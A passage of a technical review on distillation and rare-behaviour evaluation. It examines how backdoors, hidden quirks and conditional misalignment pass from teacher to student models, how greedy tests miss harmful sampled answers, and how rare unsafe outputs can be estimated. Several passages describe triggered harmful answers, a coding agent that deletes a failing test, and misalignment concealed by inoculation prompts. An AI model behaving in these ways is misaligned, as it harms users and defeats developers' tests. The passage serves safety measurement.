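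These tests didn't measure whether students act on the quirks they admit to. A student that says it favours one company's researchers may never do so. The students were also vaguer about a quirk's conditions than about its subject. Another model, which had not been told the quirk, tried to identify it from the answers. With three answers, it identified at least the subject in 78% of attempts for students and 38% for teachers. With 50 answers, it described the quirk exactly in 49% of attempts for students and 62% for teachers. Students of the animal-welfare teacher, for example, usually made it clear that they cared about animals, but not that the quirk involves withholding information from users who might harm animals.

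The choice of student mattered a great deal. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the same data admitted the quirks in only 18% of answers under the most direct prompt, less often than the teachers did. This student was smaller and had a different base model, so either difference could explain the low rate. A 70-billion-parameter student that shared the teacher's pre-training but not its later training admitted them in 63% of answers, nearly as often as the original student.

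### Why the results conflict

The table lists the main experiments. The teacher's rate is for prompts that meet the condition or, for the quirks, the most direct system prompt.

| Behaviour | Teacher's rate | Student's base model | Training signal | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after a rare trigger | 10–93% | Same family | Logits | 1–6% |
| French after a common-word trigger | 83–90% | Same or different family | Logits | 50–69% |
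| Refusal after a trigger | 98.5–100% | Same family | 3,000 texts | 1–2% |
| Refusal after a trigger | 98.5–100% | Same family | Top-1,000 logits on the same texts | 10–31% |
| French after a female name | 95.5% | Same | Logits of 29 number tokens | 23.5% |
| Deletion in ambiguous tasks | General preference | Same | 64–245 texts | 35.5% |
| Deletion after a trigger | 18–64% | Same | Up to 400 texts | No change |
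| Admitting a quirk | 22% | Same | Top-20 logits plus tail mass | 65% |
| Admitting a quirk | 22% | Different and smaller | Top-20 logits plus tail mass | 18% |

The strongest evidence is for the effect of the training signal. Mansurov and colleagues changed the signal while keeping the text the same, and Prasanna and colleagues found a difference in the same direction. Sampled text transmits general preferences from a few hundred examples, and in one case it transmitted a backdoor from millions, so it seems able to transmit conditional behaviour, but only weakly.

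How often the behaviour or its condition appears in the training data probably matters too, but the evidence is less clear. The best evidence comes from De Muri and colleagues, who varied how many instructions contained trigger words. Their rare triggers failed, while those of Mansurov and colleagues partly succeeded, even though both teams used logits. One possible reason is that most of the failed backdoors were weak even in the teacher, but this can't be the whole explanation, because one of them worked 93% of the time there. The difference may also depend on the behaviour being taught. A safety-trained student already knows how to refuse and may need only a little more training to do it more often, while giving harmful answers goes against its training.

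Mansurov and colleagues favour a broader explanation, that distillation passes on general knowledge and filters out conditional behaviour. They base this on a second set of teachers, trained on questions from two benchmarks, GPQA and ARC-Challenge. Students of these teachers improved on the benchmarks even when they trained only on number sequences the teachers generated. The evidence for GPQA is thin, because Qwen3-0.6B answered 59 of 198 questions correctly after training on the benchmark teacher's numbers and 56 after training on a clean teacher's. The gain on ARC-Challenge was much clearer, from 47.4% with the clean teacher to 56.3% with the benchmark teacher.

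The two tests also differ in how small a change they can detect. The benchmarks count the most probable answer, so a slight shift can change the result on a close question. Greedy decoding shows a refusal only if its probability rises from almost zero to become the highest of any response. Sampled text could therefore have moved both properties by a similar amount, even though only the benchmark scores changed. Some of the benchmark gain may also come from a habit of answering with a single letter, the only thing the teachers' training rewarded.

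A shared base model seems to matter most when the data contain nothing related to the behaviour. The French backdoor transferred from Llama 2 to Mistral, but the training prompts in that experiment contained the trigger words. In the deletion experiments, a Qwen2.5 student of the Llama teacher averaged 25.5%, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen2.5, and one of the student's three runs fell to 3.6%.

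No experiment varied the base model, the rarity and the signal together, so these explanations remain tentative. But truncation isn't a dependable defence, because conditional behaviour or knowledge of it reached students through heads of 20, 32 and 1,000 tokens. Every backdoor that transferred was close to certain in the teacher once the trigger appeared. No experiment has tested whether a student would inherit something the teacher does only once in 10,000 times, even under the right conditions.

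### Keeping the ability without the preference

A developer may want a teacher's skills but not its preferences. Prasanna and colleagues tested ways to separate the two by distilling a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters into Llama-3.3-70B, which was weaker at maths. A system prompt gave the teacher a favourite animal. The training text mixed ordinary instructions with competition maths, and the researchers removed every answer that mentioned the animal or anything related to it. After one pass through 16,000 examples, the student was better at maths and named the teacher's animal 34% of the time. (The preference crossed from Qwen to Llama, perhaps because it is so simple.)

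Two changes kept the gain in maths and removed most of the preference. The first was to train the student on fewer examples, repeated more often. When it trained on 1,000 examples sixteen times each, the number of training steps stayed the same but the preference fell to 2%. The sampling noise that Chen and colleagues studied could explain this, since repeating examples doesn't average it out. If so, the change may be much less effective in logit distillation, which avoids that noise. Prasanna and colleagues tested it only on text.

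The second was *inoculation prompting*. During training, a system prompt told the student that it loved the animal, so that it would attribute the trait to the prompt instead of adopting it. At test time the researchers switched to an ordinary prompt. The method worked best when the training prompt named the exact preference. Telling the student that it loved animals in general was much less effective, so a developer has to know which trait to name in the prompt.

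Inoculation can also turn a general trait into a conditional one. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him. Models trained without an inoculation prompt gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same answer format as the training data. Most models trained with one did so no more than 1% of the time, but the rate was close to 100% when the researchers put the inoculation prompt back. Some similar prompts also brought out the behaviour, including one that told the model never to adopt unexpected characters.

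Training on the model's own responses reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In another experiment from *Conditional misalignment*, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, again with an inoculation prompt. When the test included that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time when trained on its own answers and 21.6% when trained on another model's. Including written reasoning in the training data also lowered the rate.

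Diluting bad data can hide misalignment in the same way. When a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when asked what to do when bored on a fishing trip. All of these models trained on text that openly showed the bad behaviour, so a preference picked up from unrelated data may not return as easily. A developer who uses inoculation prompting in distillation should still test the student with the training prompt and similar prompts before concluding that the preference is gone.

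## How much does greedy testing miss of what a model does when sampled?

Even with the right prompt, a test that uses only the model's greedy answer can miss a behaviour. Greedy decoding is convenient for testing because it needs only one answer per prompt and gives nearly the same answer every time. But most chat services sample their answers, and a greedy answer doesn't show how probable the alternatives were.

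### Two models with the same greedy answers

Suppose two coding agents face a failing test, and a single token decides whether they diagnose it or delete it. The first agent gives deletion a probability of 49%, and the second gives it 0.01%. Under greedy decoding, neither agent deletes the test, but at a sampling temperature of 1, the first deletes it about half the time. If the same is true on every prompt in a benchmark, the agents can agree on every greedy answer even though one is 4,900 times as likely to delete a test when sampled.

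The greedy answer may not be the kind of answer the model usually gives. Suppose a response opens with "Sorry" 40% of the time and with each of three helpful phrases 20% of the time. Greedy decoding always produces the refusal, while sampling produces a helpful answer 60% of the time.

The size of the gap depends on the temperature. With two options, temperature $T$ changes the odds of the less likely one as follows:

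$$\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/T}$$

An option with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at temperature 1 rises to about 1 in 100 at temperature 2 and falls to about 2 in a million at 0.7. The model is therefore about 5,000 times as likely to take that option at temperature 2 as at 0.7, although its weights and greedy answer are the same.

Temperature has a similar effect on a deletion that takes four successive choices, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The overall rate rises to about 1 in 256 at temperature 2 and falls to about 3 in a million at 0.7. At temperature 1, a top-p cutoff of 0.95 removes the single improbable token but leaves the probability of the four-step route unchanged. At temperature 0.7, the same cutoff removes both routes, because the more likely token at each of the four steps has about 96% of the probability. This assumes that the software applies the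 temperature before the cutoff, as is usual.

Repeated use makes rare responses matter more. If a harmful response has probability $q$ on a given prompt, the chance of at least one in $k$ independent samples is $1-(1-q)^k$. A response with a probability of 1% has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples. If the greedy answer to the same prompt is safe, greedy decoding will never produce the harmful one.

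### Refusals at higher temperatures

In an early comparison, sampling made little difference to how often models complied with unsafe instructions. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, gave models 440 such instructions on 44 topics. For six models, they compared the greedy answer to each instruction with one answer sampled at temperature 0.7. Compliance rates differed by at most five percentage points, and four of the six models complied slightly more often under greedy decoding. Xie and colleagues concluded that the choice of decoding method had no significant effect, but warned that a single fixed temperature might miss some unsafe behaviour.

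*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models at higher temperatures on 2,650 prompts, about half of which called for a refusal, and sampled each prompt ten times. For prompts that a model had refused under greedy decoding, an average of 91.9% of answers at temperature 2 were still refusals. The table shows, for five of the models, the share of those prompts for which at least one of the ten answers was coherent and not a refusal.

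| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

The gap is large for several models even at temperature 1, an ordinary setting. But some of the refused prompts were harmless, so an answer that isn't a refusal may be acceptable.

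Harmful answers were much less common on prompts that the model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. At temperature 2, between 0.72% and 1.40% of the answers to these prompts were harmful, depending on the model. Howard and colleagues take this as a sign of low risk, but the figure leaves out the prompts that the model had refused, where a failure is likely to be most dangerous. A rate of 1% is also a hundred times higher than 1 in 10,000, although errors by the judge models could account for part of that rate.

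Refusals are sensitive to temperature because the first few words largely decide them. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 greedy refusals on one set of harmful requests, 87 began "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2, 43% of its answers to the requests it had refused differed from the greedy answer within the first four tokens, and about half of those did not begin like any known refusal.

All these tests also truncated the sampling, for instance to a top-p of 0.8 and a top-k of 20 for Qwen2.5-7B. Without truncation, high temperatures are hardly usable. If one token has 99% of the probability and 10,000 others share the remaining 1% equally, a temperature of 2 gives those 10,000 tokens a combined 91%. Llama-3.1's default top-p of 0.9 was not strict enough to prevent this, and nearly all of its answers at temperature 2 were gibberish, so Howard and colleagues switched it to a different truncation method. The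 refusal results therefore describe models whose least probable tokens had been removed.

The proposed fix is to generate the first few tokens greedily and check whether they begin a refusal. If they do, the system completes and returns the greedy refusal. Otherwise, it discards those tokens and samples a new answer. At temperature 2, this raised the average share of refusals preserved from 91.9% to 98.3%. A greedy test better predicts how often a deployed system refuses when it uses this fix, but the fix adds no protection on harmful prompts that the model answers under greedy decoding.

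*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often a model's decision to refuse changed between repeated runs. The rate rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. Decisions can change even at temperature 0, where decoding is greedy and involves no random choice. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, explain that rounding errors depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can vary with the other requests a server is processing. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order and change the rest of the answer.

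*The Instability of Safety* reports that a single answer agreed with the verdict from several samples 92.5% of the time across all temperatures, and it recommends at least three samples per prompt. Three samples may be enough to establish what a model usually does, but if a model gives a harmful response to a prompt 1% of the time, three samples will include one only about 3% of the time.

### How an average can hide risky prompts

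Joshi and colleagues sort prompts into three groups. A prompt is *robustly safe* if the greedy answer and all the sampled answers are safe. It has *concealed risk* if the greedy answer is safe but at least one sampled answer is harmful. Greedy testing can't distinguish these two groups. A prompt is a *greedy failure* if the greedy answer is harmful.

In one of the paper's examples, the greedy answer to a harmful request was safe, but 3 of 16 sampled completions were harmful. At that rate, about 19%, another 16 samples would have a 96% chance of including at least one harmful answer. The prompt was chosen as an illustration, so it shows that greedy testing can conceal risk but not how common concealed risk is. The paper also gives rates for seven models, but the table's caption refers to "our simulations", so those rates are not good evidence of this either.

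This example is compatible with the small differences in *SORRY-Bench*. Sampling can make a model comply where its greedy answer is a refusal, or refuse where its greedy answer complies, and the two effects can cancel out in an average. Suppose a model complies 80% of the time on 20 prompts and 5% of the time on another 80, and its greedy answer to each prompt is its usual response. Greedy testing finds 20 failures. One sample per prompt also finds 20 on average, 16 from the first group and 4 from the second. With ten samples per prompt, the model complies at least once on about 52 of the 100 prompts.

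Results from Howard and colleagues suggest that real models have a similar mix of prompts. At temperature 1, Qwen2.5-7B failed to refuse in about 5.5% of its answers to prompts it refused under greedy decoding. If every prompt had carried the same risk, about 43% of them would have had at least one failure in ten samples, but only 17% did. The failures were therefore concentrated on a minority of prompts, on which the model failed to refuse up to about a third of the time. The 5.5% average greatly understates the risk on those prompts.

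Measuring the risk on one prompt takes more samples than Joshi and colleagues suggest. They say that 32 samples can give a sharply concentrated estimate, and they support this with a standard inequality. But for an error of more than 10 percentage points, the inequality gives an upper bound of 1.05 on the probability, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Even if all 32 samples are safe, the true rate of harmful answers could be as high as 9%, at the 95% confidence level.

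### What returns after unlearning

Repeated sampling is especially relevant to unlearning, because a single answer may be enough to reveal private or dangerous information. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, drew 200 answers to each question about material that a model was supposed to have forgotten. If $c$ of $n$ answers reveal the material, they estimate the chance of at least one leak in $k$ samples as

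$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 leaks among 200 answers, for example, the estimate for ten samples is 9.8%.

The table gives their results on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors, at temperature 1 with no top-p cutoff. It shows the average chance that at least one answer reveals the correct fact. The last four rows are different unlearning methods.

| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
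|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the facts | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the facts | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 60.2% |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. That may be too strong, because the retrained model in the second row, which never saw the facts, still gave the right answer at least once in 128 samples for 62.2% of questions, presumably by guessing. NPO leaked more than that, so it probably left some knowledge behind. BLUR-NPO and LoUK never leaked more than the retrained model, so their rising rates are not clear evidence that knowledge survived.

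Guessing also makes one of their most striking examples, from a benchmark of news articles, harder to interpret. The question is which number replaced bus route 666 to Hel in Poland, and the answer is 669. Several unlearned models gave nonsense under greedy decoding but produced "669" at least once in 64 samples. The retrained model did the same, although it was never trained on the article.

RULE-GradDiff, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples the model during unlearning and adds the leaked answers to the material the model must forget. Its leak rate of 4.1% is far below the retrained model's, so the method may have taught the model to avoid the correct answers, even as guesses, without removing the knowledge.

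In the TOFU results, leakage rose with the number of samples even at temperature 0.2 when there was no top-p cutoff, but stayed nearly flat even at temperature 1 when top-p was 0.2. This makes sense because a top-p of 0.2 leaves only the most probable token whenever that token has at least 20% of the probability, so sampling becomes almost the same as greedy decoding. In the example traced token by token, the model became much more confident about the rest of the answer once it had sampled the first revealing token, so a single unlikely token can be enough to turn a safe answer into a full leak.

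A distilled model can do well on this kind of test. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) uses auxiliary models to remove knowledge while the model generates text, and also distils the result into a single model. On TOFU, the distilled model matched a retrained one on both greedy answers and repeated samples. This is encouraging because a retrained model is the right standard for comparison. The test doesn't measure how easily fine-tuning could restore the knowledge, which was the weakness of students that kept their original weights.

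### Are distilled students sharper or flatter than their teachers?

A distribution is *sharper* when it concentrates more probability on a few tokens and *flatter* when it spreads probability more widely. A student can give the same greedy answers as its teacher and still have a sharper or flatter distribution, which changes how often it does something rare when sampled.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Certainty* that a common form of on-policy distillation makes the student's output distribution sharper. The teacher is the same model as the student but also sees helpful information, such as a correct solution. They prove that this information makes the teacher less uncertain on average than the question alone would justify. The student has to imitate the teacher's confidence without seeing that information, so they expect its distribution to become too sharp.

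Zhang and colleagues' main experiments test this only indirectly, by asking models to state their confidence in words. Average stated confidence rose in all eight combinations of model, task and training method, but their table shows that the average gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed in all eight. By that measure overconfidence fell, although Zhang and colleagues say that distillation made it worse. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, one method raised average stated confidence from 90% to 97% and accuracy from 31% to 49%, so the gap fell from 59 to 48 percentage points.

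Stated confidence became less informative in some cases. On a test of tool use, the chance that Qwen3-8B gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 39.6% to 8.5%, because it almost always reported near-certainty. But a model that writes "Confidence: 0.99" doesn't necessarily have a sharp next-token distribution elsewhere in its answer, so these results are weak evidence about rare behaviour.

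The theory also doesn't settle whether the student ends up sharper than its teacher. Suppose we hold the teacher fixed and let $z$ stand for the extra information. The student that minimises the average reverse KL is

$$q(v) \propto \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log p(v \mid z)\big]\Big)$$

which is a geometric average of the teacher's distributions. If two equally common pieces of information lead the teacher to split two tokens 90/10 and 10/90, the student splits them 50/50 and is flatter than the teacher in either case. If the teacher's splits are 99/1 and 50/50, the student's is about 91/9. That is sharper than the ordinary average of the two, about 75/25, but flatter than the teacher's 99/1.

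A geometric average falls well below an ordinary average when the teacher sometimes gives a token a very low probability. Suppose the teacher gives a harmful token a probability of 1 in 100 with one piece of extra information and 1 in a million with another. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200, but the student learns the geometric average, which is about 1 in 10,000. This kind of distillation could therefore suppress a rare behaviour when some of the extra information strongly discourages it. This follows from the loss alone, and none of these experiments tested it on unsafe behaviour.

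Whether distilled students are sharper or flatter depends on the loss and on the text they train on. Among the truncated recipes described earlier, truncating the teacher but keeping the student's full softmax made students overconfident, while renormalising both models in on-policy training made some students much flatter.

Suppose the student's logits are the teacher's multiplied by a constant. A constant of 1.25 makes the student sharper than the teacher, and 0.8 makes it flatter. Neither changes the ranking of the tokens, so every greedy answer stays the same. The table shows what happens to the probability of one of two options if it is 1 in 10,000 in the teacher at temperature 1.

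| Deployment temperature | Sharper student | Teacher | Flatter student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7 in 100 million | 2 in a million | 27 in a million |
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 2 | 1 in 320 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 41 |

At temperature 1, the flatter student takes the rare option more than 60 times as often as the sharper one, but a greedy test would show no difference between them. These figures are illustrative, because real training doesn't scale all the logits equally. A student can become sharper within the head while its tail mass grows, so a rare token in the tail could become more likely even though the student looks more confident overall.

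Sharpening also helps only when the safe option is the more probable one. If the harmful option is already more probable, sharpening makes the model choose it more often, and so does lowering the temperature.

Zhang and colleagues propose a correction for overconfidence, but it probably wouldn't reverse any sharpening in the rest of the answer. Their method samples several answers from the student, measures how often they are correct and trains the student to state that success rate as its confidence. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, this changed the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 32.0 percentage points to −0.7. But the method leaves the loss on the reasoning and the answer essentially unchanged, so a student could learn to report its uncertainty accurately and still be just as likely to commit a rare unsafe act.

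Deployment settings can also make a flat distribution hard to detect, as they did for the student whose maths scores collapsed at temperature 1 but not at a lower temperature with a top-p cutoff. A developer who tests only at the milder settings may miss very different behaviour that anyone who can download the weights or change the settings could see. A fair comparison of a teacher and its student therefore needs repeated samples from both on the same prompts, at the default settings and any others users could choose. Even then, 100 samples per prompt will usually miss a response with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so behaviour that rare has to be estimated another way.

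## How can a behaviour too rare to sample be measured?

Sampling responses and counting how often a behaviour appears gives only an upper limit on its rate if it never appears. If none of $n$ independent responses shows the behaviour, its true rate is below about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, because a rate of $3/n$ would produce no cases only about 5% of the time. If a test of 1,000 responses finds no cases, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, which is thirty times higher than 1 in 10,000.

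Comparing two models takes far more responses. If the behaviour has rate $r_T$ in the teacher and $r_S$ in the student, the number needed from each is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[r_T(1-r_T)+r_S(1-r_S)\big]}{(r_S-r_T)^2}$$

A test with a 5% significance level (z = 1.96) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (z = 0.84) needs about 235,000 responses from each model to tell a teacher's rate of 1 in 10,000 from a student's rate of 2 in 10,000. If the student's rate is instead 10 in 10,000, about 11,000 responses from each are enough. For rates of 1 and 2 in a million, the test needs about 23.5 million from each.

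These numbers apply only if every response is labelled correctly. If an automated judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 safe responses, it flags about 11 in 10,000 of the teacher's responses and 12 in 10,000 of the student's. The test then needs about 1.8 million responses from each model.

When a behaviour depends on one known token at a known position, anyone with access to the logits can use the softmax to compute that token's probability exactly, without sampling. Shen and colleagues reported that a teacher gave the tool-call token a probability of about 6 in 100 million, which would be very hard to establish by counting samples. Multiplying the probabilities of a particular response's tokens gives the exact probability of that response. But most unsafe behaviour can be worded in many ways, and some of it appears only on rare prompts. *Low-probability estimation* methods estimate how often such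 behaviour occurs when ordinary sampling would probably never show it.

### Rare outputs over random inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined a simple version of the problem. Their target is

$$\Pr_{x\sim\pi}\left[\,M(x)=t\,\right]$$

where $x$ is an input drawn from a known distribution $\pi$, $M(x)$ is the model's greedy next token and $t$ is a chosen target token. All the randomness is in the inputs, so the quantity is zero for any token that is never the model's first choice.

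"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on three small transformers with one, two and four layers, using eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal strings and unconnected English words. To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They chose up to 256 target tokens per kind, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times per target, so direct sampling would produce less than one case on average, even for the most common targets.

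*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution $\rho$, in which the target is more common, and corrects for the change by weighting each case:

$$\Pr_{x\sim\pi}[M(x)=t] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\left[\frac{\pi(x)}{\rho(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right]$$

Suppose one input in a million produces the target behaviour, and we sample from a distribution that makes all such inputs more common by the same factor, so that they make up half the draws. Each of these draws then gets a weight of 2 in a million and the rest count as zero, so the average over all draws is 1 in a million.

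Wu and Hilton built $\rho$ in two ways. The first measures how much each possible token at each position raises the target's logit, then makes the tokens that raise it more common, treating every position separately. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and spending more time on inputs where the target's logit is high. The random walk can find combinations of tokens that raise the logit only when they appear together.

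*Activation extrapolation* fits a distribution to the model's internal states or logits on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target, without searching for an input that does. The better of the two versions tested records the final internal state on random inputs and splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favours the target and one containing everything else. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,000 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that give the target the highest logit. The simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

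To score an estimate $\hat P$ of a true probability $P$, they used the Itakura–Saito loss:

$$\frac{P}{\hat P} - \ln\frac{P}{\hat P} - 1$$

The loss depends only on the ratio between the estimated and true probabilities, so a tenfold error counts equally at 1 in 100,000 and at 1 in a billion. The table gives the average loss for each method, where lower is better. The constant guess in the first row represents direct sampling.

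| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined internal states | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did better, and the random walk did best on the two larger models. But an estimate gets a loss of 1.48 if it is about a quarter of the true probability or eleven times too high. Estimates this rough might show that a student's rate is a thousand times its teacher's, but not that it is double.

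Wu and Hilton still favour more work on activation extrapolation, because importance sampling fails if the search never finds a case. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to work out by treating the output as random. A hidden trigger phrase can be just as hard to find by search. It's less clear that internal states on ordinary inputs could be used to estimate how often a trigger works, and these experiments didn't include one. The method of recombining states also stopped improving with more samples while it was still less accurate than importance sampling, which suggests that the two parts it recombines are not really independent.

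### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

The loss above is infinite when an estimate is zero, and importance sampling often returns zero when it finds no case. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known true probabilities. A developer measuring a new model has no true probabilities to fit to. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that can score the raw estimates:

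$$P^{\alpha-2}\int_P^{\hat P}(t-P)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and $\alpha$ sets the relative penalties for underestimates and overestimates. At $\alpha=1.5$, the penalty for a tenfold error is about the same in either direction. At $\alpha=2$ and $\varepsilon=0$, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalises a tenfold underestimate almost five times as much as a tenfold overestimate.

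They also propose a new estimator based on *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Each internal state gets a score $s$, the target's logit minus the highest rival logit, so the target wins when $s$ is at least zero. With thresholds $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$ and $L_0=-\infty$,

$$\Pr(s \ge 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr(s\ge L_k \mid s\ge L_{k-1})$$

The method first fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the model's internal states and draws a population of artificial states from it. It discards those that score below the first threshold, copies the survivors and changes the copies at random, rejecting any change that drops a copy back below the threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats until the surviving states produce the target. If a tenth of the population survived at each of six levels, the estimate would be 1 in a million.

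On the same benchmark, the new estimator beat every earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models at $\alpha=1.5$, and tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. The recombination method did better at $\alpha=2$ because it tends to overestimate. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. These results reverse the earlier conclusion that importance sampling beats methods based on internal states, though part of the reversal probably comes from scoring the raw estimates.

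The new estimator's advantage comes mostly from the rarest targets, whose true probabilities are also the least certain. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so the estimate used as its true value has a standard error of about 48%. The splitting method can also reach internal states that no real text would produce, and its results depend on how well the fitted distribution matches the real one.

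A method that overestimates may suit a developer who wants to avoid missing a danger, but it can mislead in a comparison between models. Parulekar and Liu found that the recombination method overestimates most for the rarest events. If it estimated a teacher's rate of 1 in a billion as 1 in 10 million, and a student's rate of 1 in a million as 3 in a million, the student would appear 30 times as likely as the teacher to show the behaviour, when it is actually 1,000 times as likely.

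### Forecasting from a small test to deployment

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the highest elicitation probabilities in a large deployment from the highest ones in a much smaller test. A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that a sampled response to it shows the behaviour. Counting one answer per prompt can't show this probability, which can be 1 in 1,000 for a query whose tested answer was safe. A test without a single failure therefore still contains information about risk.

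The prediction relies on extreme-value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent quantities tends towards one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, by analogy with training. A model's error falls predictably as training computation grows, and drawing more queries is a little like searching harder for the worst one. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

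They convert each elicitation probability $p_x$ into a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p_x)$. If the maximum score follows a Gumbel distribution, the share $S(\psi)$ of queries that score above $\psi$ satisfies, for high scores,

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

with $a$ negative. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, which is $-(\log n + b)/a$, and reversing the conversion gives a probability. This implies that $-\log p_x$ for the worst queries shrinks by the same factor whenever $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-8}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so the forecast is $10^{-4.5}$ for one in 10,000 and about $10^{-3.4}$, or 1 in 2,400, for one in 100,000.

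To test this, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, along with their base models. In most of these experiments, the behaviour was producing one specific harmful sentence, whose probability they could compute without sampling.

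The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler forecast, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value forecasts.

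They also ran a smaller test in which any response containing a key piece of harmful information counted. They estimated each query's elicitation probability from 100 to 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half. This test is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it's easier in that it leaves less room for a large error. With at most 500 responses per query, every measured probability is either zero or at least 1 in 500.

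In a later test, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For Qwen3-0.6B, a forecast from 250 prompts underestimated the highest probability in a set of 2,050 by 1.8 orders of magnitude, although the second set was only about eight times as large. They chose this example to illustrate a large error, but the underestimate was larger in eight of the 40 test sets for that model.

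The forecast is accurate only if the line stays straight far beyond the test data and the test includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. If one deployment prompt in 100,000 contains a trigger phrase, a test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly miss it. The line is then fitted only to ordinary prompts, so it can't be used to predict how the model responds to the trigger.

Schwarzer and Niekum also point out that the shape of the tail is a property of the model. They trained models to have tails that are easier to forecast, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. Since training can change the shape, distillation may well change it unintentionally, so an accurate forecast for a teacher doesn't show that the same method will work for its student.

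### Whole responses from larger models

Elicitation probabilities are expensive to measure when a harmful response can take any form. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of samples by applying importance sampling to responses instead of prompts. They first make an unsafe version of the model by adding a steering vector that weakens refusals. They sample responses from this version and have a judge model label each one. Each harmful response $y$ to prompt $x$ then counts with weight

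$$\frac{p_{\text{original}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(y\mid x)}$$

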